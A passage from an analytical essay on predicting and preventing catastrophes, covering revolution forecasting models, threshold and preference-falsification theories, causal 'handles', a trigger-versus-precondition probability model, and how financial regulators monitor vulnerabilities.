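The test was also easier than a real forecast. The imaginary analyst set the weights with earlier data, but Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four conditions after looking at outbreaks up to 2003. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model performed relatively poorly in more recent years. They found that this was not entirely due to the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010, which broke out in autocracies even though Goldstone and colleagues had found full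 autocracies to be among the safest regimes. They conclude that the drivers of instability change over time, which means that a list of preconditions that worked well for the 1990s can be out of date fifteen years later. They also warn against treating a successful forecast as proof that its theory is right.

### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

In 2010 Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, forecast in the journal *Nature* that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He used a version of the stress indicator that Stone had attacked. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give its formula:

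political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress.

Mass mobilisation potential is high when workers' wages are low relative to GDP per head and when many people live in cities or are in their twenties. Elite mobilisation potential is high when too many people compete for elite incomes and government posts. State fiscal distress is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

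The formula answers part of Stone's complaint because it shows how the factors combine. By multiplying popular misery, elite rivalry and state weakness, Turchin makes the strong assumption that all three are necessary for high stress. Stress is close to zero whenever any one of them is, and doubling all three makes it eight times as high. He and Korotayev support this with studies of about twenty historical crises, and report that misery alone does not account for when such crises begin and end.

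A 2020 retrospective found that riots and anti-government demonstrations in the United States each became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010. It found the same pattern in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. Extending the existing trend would not have predicted this rise, because unrest in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years.

The forecast deserves some credit, but it is weaker evidence than Turchin and Korotayev suggest. Turchin was assessing his own forecast. The database counts any peaceful protest of at least 100 people as a demonstration, and after 2010 such protests outnumbered riots in the United States by five to one, whereas in the late 1960s riots were more common. A rise in peaceful protest falls far short of the breakdown of a state. Turchin and Korotayev also compared the American riot counts with a second database and found similar broad trends, but that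 comparison stopped in 2010, so the evidence for the later increase, which is the part that matters, comes from only one database.

The results from France, Italy and Spain are also ambiguous. Turchin and Korotayev had no full model of these countries, yet unrest rose there at about the same time as in Britain and America. They count this as evidence for the theory, but a shared outside cause, such as an economic shock or the example of protests abroad, could also have affected all five countries at once. They acknowledge that the indicator leaves out such influences.

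Turchin's forecast did not say when in the decade the unrest would come. The journalist Elyse DeFranco reported in 2020 that he had predicted extreme instability for that year, partly because American unrest seems to peak about every fifty years and had last done so around 1970. Turchin and Korotayev reply that the forecast covered the whole decade and that their model did not include the fifty-year cycle, though they did expect a peak around 2020. They compare revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly and more or less predictably, but the event that releases it may be impossible to foresee.

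In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests and riots spread across the country. Turchin and Korotayev call the killing a trigger and expect more triggers to follow until the underlying pressures ease. This is the same as Bundy's streetcar argument. It is more convincing here than for July 1914, because a large country is likely to have many incidents in ten years that could start a protest, and a protest, unlike the war in 1914, does not need the consent of an emperor and a chancellor.

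### Do states become fragile with age?

Turchin measured particular pressures. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) instead asked whether states become more fragile with age, whatever the cause. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), they applied it to 324 premodern states from a period of 5,000 years. A person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, but a state's risk of ending rose steeply for its first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last much longer than usual.

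Scheffer and colleagues point out that conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts are easy to spot and have received most of the attention, but they think that what makes a state resilient to such events matters just as much. If droughts strike old and young states equally often but destroy more of the old ones, the old ones must have become less able to recover. The rise in risk with age does not establish this by itself, since older states might also have been richer and attracted more invaders. The risk may level off after two centuries because states stop weakening, or because the weakest have already collapsed and the more resilient ones remain. Such selection cannot explain the earlier rise, however, because removing the weakest states should lower the average risk. Something apparently made states more vulnerable during their first two centuries, but such a slow change does not help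 predict when a state will collapse.

### Why revolts still come as a surprise

A state can also become more fragile while looking stronger. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) mathematically models factions that choose between accepting the status quo and starting a costly rebellion. In the model, a little discontent is usually harmless, but it can set off a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its rulers are most powerful. Lawson and Oak had no precise historical data to test the model against, so this pattern remains a possibility rather than a finding about real empires. It suggests why people inside a state might misread its condition.

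The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that even someone who knew a crowd's mood almost perfectly could fail to predict what it would do. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, and someone with a threshold of 80 will wait until 80 others have started.

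Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds for joining a riot of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That one rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, the same person would break the window, but nobody would join. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters would fall from 100 to one.

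Granovetter gives a general rule for this. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. In the first crowd this does not happen until everyone has joined. In the second it happens after one person.

The trigger is the same in both crowds, but one person in one of them is slightly more cautious. A survey of the city would probably miss this difference in preconditions, so measuring conditions more carefully might not make such riots predictable. Granovetter also shows that the result doesn't require thresholds to be spread uniformly. In a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the thresholds become more varied, then jumps to nearly 100 when their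 standard deviation passes about 12.2.

Chance can make one city look more rebellious than another. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold for joining a riot, from 0% to 99% of the crowd already rioting, is equally common. About half of these crowds will produce at most one rioter, because the people needed to start or spread a riot happen to be missing. Or suppose each street incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot. A town with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten incidents has only a 35% chance, even if its people are no angrier.

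People in Granovetter's model are unrealistically consistent, because they always join when their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them sometimes join early or hold back. A small amount of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability. In the crowd where nobody has a threshold of 1, somebody with a threshold of 2 may join the lone window-breaker anyway, and the riot can continue from there. The effect was stronger in larger groups. But the same randomness could also start a revolt in a crowd with too few instigators, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Their result makes it more plausible to forecast that a large and discontented population will eventually revolt, though the date would still depend on when a few people happened to act out of character.

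In a dictatorship, people's thresholds are also hard to find out. Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who dislike their government hide their dislike, which he calls preference falsification, as long as the opposition seems weak. They weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of lying. When the opposition appears to grow, even slightly, some of them find it safe to speak out. That makes the opposition look larger, and others follow.

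Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. The shah's opponents didn't foresee his fall either. Ayatollah Khomeini promised in public that the monarchy was about to fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out. Lenin made a similar mistake in Switzerland a few weeks before the tsar fell in 1917, when he predicted that people of his age would die before revolution came to Russia.

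Kuran later used the same theory to explain the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe. Many people there privately despised their communist governments but supported them in public, and so misled one another about how weak those governments were. Once enough of them lost their fear, opposition grew very quickly. Most of these revolutions would not have counted for or against the Task Force, because Goldstone and colleagues left out peaceful transitions to democracy.

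Kuran also has an explanation for why such events look inevitable afterwards. In 1856, Alexis de Tocqueville thought that chance had played no part in the outbreak of the French Revolution, although he knew it had surprised the world. In Kuran's view, a revolution exposes hidden conflicts, so historians have plenty of grievances from which to construct a cause, and they overestimate how much of this anyone could have known at the time. The same effect may partly account for Stone's century of preconditions.

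Kuran chose to study revolutions that nobody had anticipated, so his cases cannot show how common such surprises are. His theory is also hard to test in advance, because it concerns opinions people hide. But it does give a reason to be suspicious when a dictatorship seems calm. The absence of protest may mean that people are content, or only that each is waiting for someone else to go first.

### Who is at risk, and when

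The Task Force results suggest that conditions predict which countries are vulnerable much better than they predict when those countries will break down. Between 1995 and 2004, 14 of the 21 outbreaks happened in the tenth of countries that Goldstone and colleagues ranked as riskiest. That is about an 11% chance per country per year. If the chance stayed the same every year, 45% of such countries would have an outbreak within five years and 70% within ten. Goldstone and colleagues estimated separately, from their original samples, that almost half of the countries entering this group have an outbreak within five years and nearly 70% within ten. These figures are about what one would expect if no year were much more dangerous than the others.

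The model also improved little as an outbreak came closer. It was about 75% accurate with data from four years before, a little over 80% with data from two years before, and only slightly better with data from the previous year. If the conditions showed how soon an outbreak would come, the previous year's data should have been far more informative. Many of the table's false alarms may therefore have correctly identified fragile countries in years when nothing triggered an outbreak. An analyst with this ranking in 1995 would have had about a dozen countries to watch most closely. On average, one or two of them would break down each year, and the ranking gave little indication of which would be next.

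## When does removing the trigger help more than changing the conditions?

A government can know which dozen countries are most likely to break down without knowing what to do about it, because the best predictors may be conditions that nobody can change. Wars in neighbouring countries were among the strongest warning signs that Goldstone and colleagues found, but a country can't change its location. Germany's location between France and Russia is also part of the best explanation of its war plan in 1914.

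People can also prevent things they cannot explain. In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, the philosopher William Dray imagines Florence Nightingale and her nurses discovering that dirt causes disease without knowing about germs. They notice that dirty hospitals have more deaths from disease. When they clean a hospital, the disease rate falls, and when they let the cleaning slip, it rises again. Dray thinks this is enough to show that dirt is a cause. Explaining a disaster is therefore a separate task from finding the best way to prevent the next one, and a historian who has explained a disaster well may have little to offer on prevention.

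### Causes as handles

Dray was building on R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher and historian who thought that "cause" had at least three meanings. In history, to cause an action is to give somebody a motive for it, as the murders in Sarajevo gave Austria-Hungary's leaders a motive for attacking Serbia. In theoretical science, Collingwood thought, people would do better to talk of laws than of causes. In practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, the cause of a thing is, in Dray's paraphrase, "the handle by means of which we can control it", and this is the meaning that matters for prevention. A mosquito bite is the cause of malaria in this sense, and a damp room is the cause of mouldy books. In *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (1938), Collingwood suggested that people who use the word this way should speak of means and ends instead.

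People differ in which conditions they can change. Collingwood's example is a car that skids on a bend and overturns. For the driver, the cause is taking the corner too fast. For the county surveyor it is the road surface, and for the manufacturer it is the design of the car. They can all agree on the facts, because each picks out the condition that he or she could have changed. The same applies to a virus that terrorists design with an AI system's help. The company that runs the system can refuse dangerous requests and a health ministry can add hospital beds, but neither can do both. Whether to target the trigger or the preconditions may therefore depend on who is acting.

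Collingwood went further and held that a condition nobody can control is not a cause at all. That would mean that an untreatable genetic disease has no cause, which is hard to accept. The philosopher James Woodward avoids this problem. His *From Handles to Interventions* (2014) connects Collingwood's ideas with current theories of causation. According to *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016), Woodward counts X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X, even a hypothetical one, would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. Germany's location can therefore be a cause of its war plan, even though nobody can use that location to control the plan.

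Woodward's definition also sets a strict standard for claims about policy, because the intervention must change X alone and not affect Y by any other route. Suppose a government arrests everyone who might start a riot, and the arrests enrage the rest of the city. If riots become more common, that does not show that the people arrested were harmless, because the government removed some triggers but also worsened a precondition.

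### Five tests for a target

One test for a target is whether a particular person or organisation can act on it, which follows directly from Collingwood's handle. A second test is whether they can foresee it, though they may not need to know the date or place. A forester who expects campfires every August can ban them without knowing who would have lit one.

Woodward calls a causal relationship stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. The link between one spark and a forest fire is unstable, because it depends on how dry the wood is. The link between preventing that spark and preventing the fire is also unstable, because another spark could start the fire. The value of targeting a trigger therefore depends partly on how easily another trigger could replace it.

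He calls a relationship specific when it comes close to having one cause for one effect. For prevention, it is more useful to call a factor specific to the extent that it is present where catastrophes happen and absent where they do not. Political murders have low specificity in this sense. Assassins killed the empress of Austria in 1898, the king of Italy in 1900 and the king of Greece in 1913, and no general war followed. The European alliances are hardly more specific, since they were also in place during the crises that passed peacefully. A target with low specificity can still be worth acting on, but most of the effort will go into cases that would have been harmless anyway.

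The last test is whether there is enough time to change the conditions. A ten-year programme to clear dead wood does nothing about this summer's fires. The tests give roughly these results for the forest.

| Target | Can people foresee it? | Can they act on it? | Is it specific to large fires? | Can something else replace it? | How soon would action help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campfires (trigger) | Yes, in the holiday season | Yes, with a ban | No, most do no harm | Partly, lightning can | Within days |
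| Lightning (trigger) | The season, but not the spot | Hardly | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Dead wood (precondition) | Yes | Yes, by clearing it | Somewhat | Not easily | Over several years |
| Drought (precondition) | Partly | Hardly | Somewhat | Not easily | Over decades, if at all |

A forester can't decide whether to spend money on something just by knowing whether it is a trigger or a precondition. Results differ widely between the two triggers, campfires and lightning, and between the two preconditions, drought and dead wood. Campfires are a better target than drought for almost anybody, but dead wood is a better target than lightning.

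### A model with two numbers

A simple model makes it possible to compare the two kinds of target. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose triggers arrive at an average rate of *r* per year, and each has a conversion probability *p*, the chance that it leads to catastrophe under present conditions. Over *T* years, one would expect *rT* triggers, of which *rpT* would convert. If the triggers are independent of one another, the chance that none of them converts is

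exp(−*rpT*),

where exp(−*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*.

With two triggers a year, a 5% conversion probability and a period of ten years, *rpT* is 1 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37%. A rougher calculation, which assumes exactly twenty triggers, each with a 95% chance of passing harmlessly, gives a 36% chance that all of them do.

| What happens | Expected conversions in ten years | Chance of no catastrophe |
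|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | 1.00 | 37% |
| People block a quarter of triggers | 0.75 | 47% |
| People halve the conversion probability | 0.50 | 61% |
| People halve it, but only after five years | 0.75 | 47% |
| It rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.10 | 1.20 | 30% |
| People hold it at 0.02 | 0.40 | 67% |

The formula multiplies *r* by *p*, so blocking half the triggers would give 61%, the same as halving the conversion probability. Halving the conversion probability does much better than blocking a quarter of triggers only because it is a larger reduction. The choice between removing triggers and changing conditions therefore depends on how far people can reduce each number and what each reduction would require.

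Substitutes make triggers harder to reduce. Suppose people block a share *b* of all triggers, and new ones replace a share *s* of those they block. The rate then becomes

*r*(1 − *b*(1 − *s*)).

Blocking half the triggers reduces their number by only a quarter if new ones replace half of those blocked. If new ones replace all of those blocked, as when the head of Mackie's criminal organisation sends somebody else, blocking achieves nothing. Bundy's streetcars were also interchangeable, but nobody had to send a replacement because the next one was already on its way.

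One drawback of changing conditions is delay. If a reform halves the conversion probability but takes five years to take effect, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the decade is 47%, the same as for blocking a quarter of triggers immediately. A government that expects a reform to take that long should compare it with what it could do about triggers in the meantime.

The largest gain in the table comes from preventing conditions from getting worse. When *p* rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.10, averaging 0.06, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 30%. Holding *p* at 0.02 raises the chance to 67%. Two-thirds of the danger in the rising case falls in the last five years, so someone who measured it at the start would find it low and might see no reason to act. This is a good argument for watching preconditions early, provided people can tell which ones are getting worse and stop them.

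### Two cases where the trigger is the better target

The model assumes a steady supply of triggers, but sometimes there is only one. Suppose an event will happen unless somebody stops it, nothing could replace it, and it has a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe. Halving that chance by changing the conditions would leave it at 20%, whereas cancelling the event would reduce it to zero.

If Lebow is right that very few provocations could have started a general war in 1914, the archduke's visit to Sarajevo was close to being one of them. It passes several of the tests well. Somebody had already thrown a bomb at his car that morning, so a second attack was easy to foresee. A few people, including the archduke, had time to cancel the rest of the programme and would have lost almost nothing by doing so. They did not know that a world war might depend on their decision, but saving the archduke's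 life was reason enough to cancel. A small precaution against a trigger can be worthwhile even for people who don't know how bad the conditions are.

Removing triggers also works well when the danger will soon pass. Suppose again that there are two triggers a year, each with a 5% chance of converting, but that this chance drops to zero after five years. If nobody acts, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. Blocking half the triggers raises it to 78%. A reform that takes five years to take effect leaves it at 61%, because the danger has passed by then.

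Lebow's account of Europe resembles this case, since he thinks the window for war would have closed by about 1917. Levy's reply to him also matters, because generals who look harder for a pretext as the deadline approaches will make triggers more frequent. If the rate of triggers doubled over those five years, blocking half of them would only bring the chance of peace back to 61%, but that is still much better than the 37% chance if none were blocked.

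Delay is worth less when the danger is permanent. With two triggers a year and a 5% conversion probability, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/(*rp*), or ten years. Blocking a quarter of triggers would extend the wait to about thirteen years, and halving the conversion probability would extend it to twenty. To prevent the catastrophe rather than delay it, people would have to use the extra years to keep reducing the trigger rate or the conversion probability until the danger had almost disappeared.

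### The charge of "trigger fixation"

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre that studies how global crises affect one another, has made one of the strongest recent cases for concentrating on conditions. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) sets out in full the "stress-trigger-crisis" model on which that case rests. Over years or decades, stresses such as rising inequality or climate heating wear down a system's resilience, which is its ability to absorb a shock and recover. A trigger then pushes the weakened system into crisis.

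They picture the system as a ball that is always moving in a hollow. Ordinary shocks push the ball up the sides, but it rolls back. Stresses gradually make the hollow shallower, until a once-harmless push sends the ball over the edge. Preventing only the latest push leaves the hollow just as shallow.

Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, apply the model to the COVID-19 pandemic. The trigger was the virus's jump to humans and its rapid spread among them. The stresses included growing contact between people and wild animals, fast worldwide transport, and the poor condition of many hospitals. The 14 global stresses they consider most significant include the spread of artificial intelligence. They argue that AI's capabilities are outpacing its governance and that it is displacing workers, creating cybersecurity threats and feeding arms races. They therefore treat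 AI mainly as a stress that makes other systems easier to disrupt, rather than as a source of triggers.

Lawrence and Homer-Dixon call the opposite approach "trigger fixation". In *Let's avoid 'trigger fixation'*, they accused Doug Ford, the premier of Ontario, of it during Canada's record 2023 wildfire season. Ford had dismissed any connection with climate change, saying that lightning started about half the fires and careless campers the other half. Lawrence and Homer-Dixon accept that lightning and campers start fires, but object that talking about them lets politicians avoid harder work such as cutting carbon emissions. They think people make the same mistake about COVID-19 when they argue over whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory, and pay much less attention to what is making outbreaks more frequent.

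The political part of this charge is persuasive. A leader who blames a careless camper can punish somebody and avoid paying for an expensive programme. People also tend to worry about whatever has been in the news. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that this may be why only four of the top ten risks in the World Economic Forum's 2023 report were still in the top ten the next year. Slow processes can hardly have changed that much in a year.

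The institute favours targeting stresses mainly because they can be tracked, whereas triggers are largely random. Lawrence and colleagues write that so long as stresses keep getting worse, "one trigger event or another will almost inevitably come along". But random events can still occur at a predictable rate. No one knows which camper will leave a fire burning, but if Ford's rough figure is right, campers start about half of all wildfires. A campfire ban that prevented half of those fires would block a quarter of all triggers. In the earlier model, that would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 37% to 47%. The ban could also take effect within days, long before any cut in emissions made the forest less dry.

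Many triggers are deliberate rather than random. Somebody who wants to start a war or a riot will probably wait until conditions are favourable, so triggers may become more common when the conversion probability is highest. That makes preconditions more important than the simple model suggests. But police can find and stop people who are planning an attack, whereas they cannot prevent a natural trigger such as lightning.

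Stresses can also produce triggers. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of greenhouse gases, which may cause the extreme weather event that pushes an ecosystem past its tipping point. Reducing such a stress lowers both the number of triggers and the conversion probability in the model. If a reform halved the conversion probability and cut the number of triggers by a quarter, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise to 69%, compared with 61% if it only halved the conversion probability. This combined effect is a better argument for concentrating on conditions than the supposed randomness of triggers.

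People can track many stresses, but tracking a stress is different from forecasting a crisis. Lawrence and colleagues concede that no stress analysis had precisely predicted when and where a system would tip into crisis. The Political Instability Task Force was much better at predicting where instability would occur than when. Some conditions are very hard to track, such as the hidden opinions Kuran describes or the thresholds at which people in Granovetter's crowds join in.

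Global stresses also do poorly on specificity. If all 14 are getting worse everywhere, they cannot explain why one country is in crisis and its neighbour isn't, or why the crisis came this year. They help explain this only when researchers measure how much they differ between places. A stress can also be easy to measure but very hard to change. Scientists track the planet's temperature closely, but a provincial premier has little control over it. Large economies can limit warming by cutting emissions together over decades, while Ontario can reduce its fire risk by clearing dead wood and banning campfires.

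Lawrence and colleagues give the best reason not to always target stresses. They advise analysts to find out whether a crisis is over-determined or each of its causes is necessary, because removing a single cause prevents the crisis only if that cause is necessary. Their diagrams join stresses to triggers with a multiplication sign, which suggests that a crisis needs both. If so, removing every trigger would work as well as removing every stress. Their case against targeting triggers therefore rests on triggers being too numerous and too easily replaced. That is often true, but analysts need to check it for each kind of catastrophe.

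### Risk factors

Low specificity makes a factor less useful as a warning sign, but it can make the factor a better target. Woodward points out that smoking has many different effects, almost all bad, which makes reducing it more worthwhile. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies a similar idea to existential catastrophes, which he defines as those that destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example by causing extinction. He calls anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe an existential risk factor, even if it could not cause one by itself. He compares these factors to smoking and lack of exercise, which are not diseases but which doctors take very seriously.

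To measure a factor's contribution, Ord compares the probability of existential catastrophe at the factor's present level with the probability at its lowest possible level. If *X* is the catastrophe and *f* is the level of the factor, the contribution is

Pr(*X* | *f* = present level) − Pr(*X* | *f* = lowest level).

His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that no such war would occur. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so great-power war contributes between one and two percentage points, which is more than he attributes to several dangers that could destroy humanity directly, such as asteroids.

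Ord's risk factors differ from preconditions because they only have to raise the probability of catastrophe, not be necessary for it. A risk factor such as a great-power war might also be a trigger, if it led directly to the use of a catastrophic weapon. His definition is useful because it puts very different targets on a single scale, including those that aren't clearly triggers or preconditions.

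One weakness of Ord's estimate is that it is based on what we should believe if we learned that there would be no great-power war. A century without one would probably also have better diplomacy and more trust between governments, which might reduce other risks too. Preventing a war by narrower means, such as a more frightening nuclear deterrent, might bring none of those benefits. Woodward's standard would require changing only whether the war happens. Ord's estimate of a tenth is therefore probably too high for some ways of preventing war, and it might be too low for others.

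Knowing a factor's total contribution also helps little in deciding where to spend the next million pounds. A government may be unable to eliminate great-power rivalry but able to halve a smaller factor. For such decisions, Ord recommends considering how much a small change in the factor would change the probability of catastrophe. The choice again depends partly on who can act and how soon.

### Does preventing small events store up danger?

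Some people think blocking a trigger can make matters worse, whereas in the cases discussed so far it has at worst achieved nothing. Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, and the political scientist Mark Blyth argued this in *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011), an essay on the uprising in Egypt. They think governments that suppress every small disturbance create systems that look calm but are very fragile. When the disturbance finally comes, it is enormous, and people blame whatever set it off. Like the Cascade Institute, they want analysts to study the fragility of the system rather than the event.

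Forest fires are the standard example. If firefighters put out every small fire, dead wood accumulates and the next large fire has more to burn. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation* (Kreider et al., 2024) simulates a different effect, called "suppression bias". Firefighters are much better at putting out fires in mild weather than in extreme weather, so the fires that escape are mostly severe. In the simulation, suppression bias increased fire severity over a human lifetime more than fuel accumulation or climate change alone did.

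Suppression bias and accumulation have different implications for prevention, and the earlier model can show why. Suppose the twenty triggers expected in a decade consist of fifteen weak ones, each with a 1% chance of converting, and five strong ones, each with a 17% chance. The average is 5%, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37% as before. If people block all the weak triggers and none of the strong ones, the average conversion probability of the remaining triggers rises to 17%, so triggers appear to have become more than three times as dangerous. Yet the policy has helped a little, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe has risen to 43%.

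Accumulation can reverse this result. If blocking the weak triggers also lets fuel build up, so that each strong trigger has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe instead of 17%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 29%, and it would have been better to leave the weak triggers alone. The break-even point is a 20% chance per strong trigger. Anyone who argues that suppression stores up danger therefore has to show that it makes the remaining triggers more dangerous than they would otherwise have been, not just that the disasters which still happen are large.

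A small forest fire reduces the danger of a later one by burning some of the fuel, but a political crisis often makes later crises more dangerous. The Balkan crises before 1914 removed none of the conditions that made war likely and left the next crisis harder to settle, so preventing them would probably have made Europe safer.

Taleb and Blyth's argument is stronger for dictatorships. A government that bans protest removes the occasions for revolt but leaves people's grievances in place, and it loses a way of finding out how large they are. But the low risk that Goldstone and colleagues found in full autocracies is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppression generally makes states fragile, though the Arab uprisings fit it much better. Taleb and Blyth wrote just after one of the Arab regimes had fallen, when it was easy to overlook the autocracies that had survived.

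Small disasters might also make people safer by teaching them something, even if they use up no fuel, though people do not always learn from them. Lawrence and colleagues think the pandemic could have left the world much better prepared but instead left health systems much as they were, with exhausted staff and more misinformation about vaccines. Exercises can teach some of the same lessons without the deaths, just as foresters reduce fuel by lighting controlled fires on days they choose.

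Whether suppressing a small event is dangerous therefore depends on what the event would have used up or what people would have learned from it. Stopping a group from releasing a virus does not make the next group more capable. The danger could still grow if years without an attack persuaded a health ministry to close its spare wards, but that is a reason to keep the wards open while still stopping attacks.

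## How do finance and accident investigation divide their attention?

Bank regulators and accident investigators face the same choice as the forester, and they have long records of how their choices turned out. Over the past few decades, both have shifted attention from triggers to conditions. Finance has better statistics, while accident investigators have argued more about how far back from an event to look.

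### Why the subprime losses were too small

The financial crisis of 2007-09 began in American housing. Lenders had made many subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, and many of these borrowers stopped paying when house prices fell. Banks in several countries failed or needed rescuing, and a deep recession followed. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, throughout the crisis, separated its triggers from its vulnerabilities in testimony to the official inquiry (Bernanke, 2010). The triggers were the events or factors that started the crisis, and the vulnerabilities were the structural weaknesses that spread and amplified the first shocks. His vulnerabilities are preconditions, though some of his triggers developed over months rather than days.

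Americans owed more than $1 trillion on subprime mortgages. Bernanke (2012), in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, puts the potential losses at hundreds of billions of dollars. The world's stock markets sometimes lose more than that in a single day without any obvious harm to the economy. Subprime losses could therefore have caused the financial crisis only if something magnified them.

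Bernanke argues against treating the overall fall in house prices, which wiped out nearly $7 trillion on paper, as the real trigger. He says much of the fall came after the worst of the crisis and was probably a result of it. He also notes that the collapse of internet company shares a few years earlier destroyed more than $8 trillion but was followed by only a short, mild recession and no major financial instability.

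The most important vulnerability was short-term funding. Many financial firms outside ordinary banking, known as shadow banks, bought long-term assets with loans they had to renew every few days or weeks. On 30 July 2007, the German bank IKB announced that it needed rescuing because an investment vehicle it sponsored could no longer renew such loans. None of the vehicle's securities was in default, and only some were connected to subprime mortgages. But its lenders found it easier to withdraw their money than to find out whether it was safe. In August, the American market for this kind of borrowing shrank by almost $200 billion.

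Leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets, made the panic worse. If a firm has $10 million of its own and lenders will fund 90% of any securities it offers as collateral, it can hold $100 million of securities. If nervous lenders will fund only 80%, it can hold only $50 million and has to sell half its holdings. When many firms do this at once, prices fall and lenders become even more nervous.

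No US agency had the job of watching for this. Regulators examined individual banks, while many shadow banks had no effective supervisor and did not have to report how much risk they were taking. Bernanke admits that regulators, including the Federal Reserve, did not always forcefully use the authority they had.

The comparison with internet shares supports Bernanke's view, but it shows that the type of trigger mattered. He thinks the two collapses had different effects mainly because many kinds of investors shared the losses on internet shares, while the mortgage losses fell heavily on a few highly leveraged firms. A loss of the same size elsewhere might not have caused a crisis. Still, triggers in 2007 were easier to replace than the assassination in Sarajevo in 1914. Bernanke names another trigger that frightened short-term lenders, a sudden stop in lending to risky companies in June 2007.

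### Watching conditions and building buffers

The Federal Reserve now organises its monitoring around the distinction between shocks and vulnerabilities. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that shocks are "inherently difficult to predict", whereas staff can track vulnerabilities as they grow or shrink. The report covers four kinds of vulnerability: high asset prices, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and funding that investors can withdraw quickly. In May 2026, business and household debt had fallen to its lowest level relative to GDP since the early 2000s, but leverage at hedge funds was near a record high.

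The Federal Reserve still asks about triggers. Twice a year it publishes a survey of the shocks that most worry people who work in financial markets. In autumn 2025 none of them mentioned an oil shock. By the following spring, when the conflict with Iran was already under way, 70% did. The answers seem to follow the news, much like the World Economic Forum's list of top risks, so they are a poor basis for long-term plans. The Fed uses them mainly to ask how a given shock would spread through the financial system in its current state.

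Regulators can also act on what they measure, for example by using the countercyclical capital buffer. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before anyone else loses money. The regulator makes banks hold extra capital when risks are building up and removes that requirement when losses arrive.

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans and £10 billion of capital, and the regulator requires capital worth 10% of loans, including a 2% buffer. If the bank loses £2 billion on those loans, it has £98 billion of loans and £8 billion of capital. To get back to 10%, it could cut its lending to £80 billion, which would hurt businesses just as the economy was weakening. If the regulator instead releases the buffer, the requirement falls to 8% and the bank can keep all its remaining loans.

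The buffer lowers the conversion probability without anyone having to predict the trigger. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the buffer. The committee normally gives banks a year's notice of an increase but can make cuts immediately. In March 2020, it cut the buffer from 1% to zero because of the pandemic. British banks kept lending that year, but the government was also guaranteeing loans and paying wages, so it is hard to tell how much the buffer helped.

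### What a boom can predict

Bernanke chose which vulnerabilities to list after the crisis, as Stone had chosen the preconditions of the English Civil War after the war, so Bernanke's account cannot show how often such vulnerabilities lead to a crisis. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studies this with data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016, including the many years without a crisis.

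"Predictable Financial Crises" places a country in the "red zone" if its debt relative to GDP and the price of the matching asset have both grown quickly over three years, with debt growth in the top fifth of all cases and price growth in the top third. It applies this test separately to business debt with share prices and to household debt with house prices. The chance of a financial crisis within three years was around 40% in the red zone, compared with about 7% when neither debt nor prices had grown quickly.

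Debt growth alone was a much weaker signal. A rise two standard deviations above average increased the risk of a crisis within three years by only about 11 percentage points. A researcher who tested debt and asset prices separately might have concluded that crises are nearly unpredictable, which is roughly what Bernanke and other leading officials believed.

The table shows how well different versions of the warning worked.

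| Warning | Warnings followed by a crisis within three years | Crises that had a warning in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
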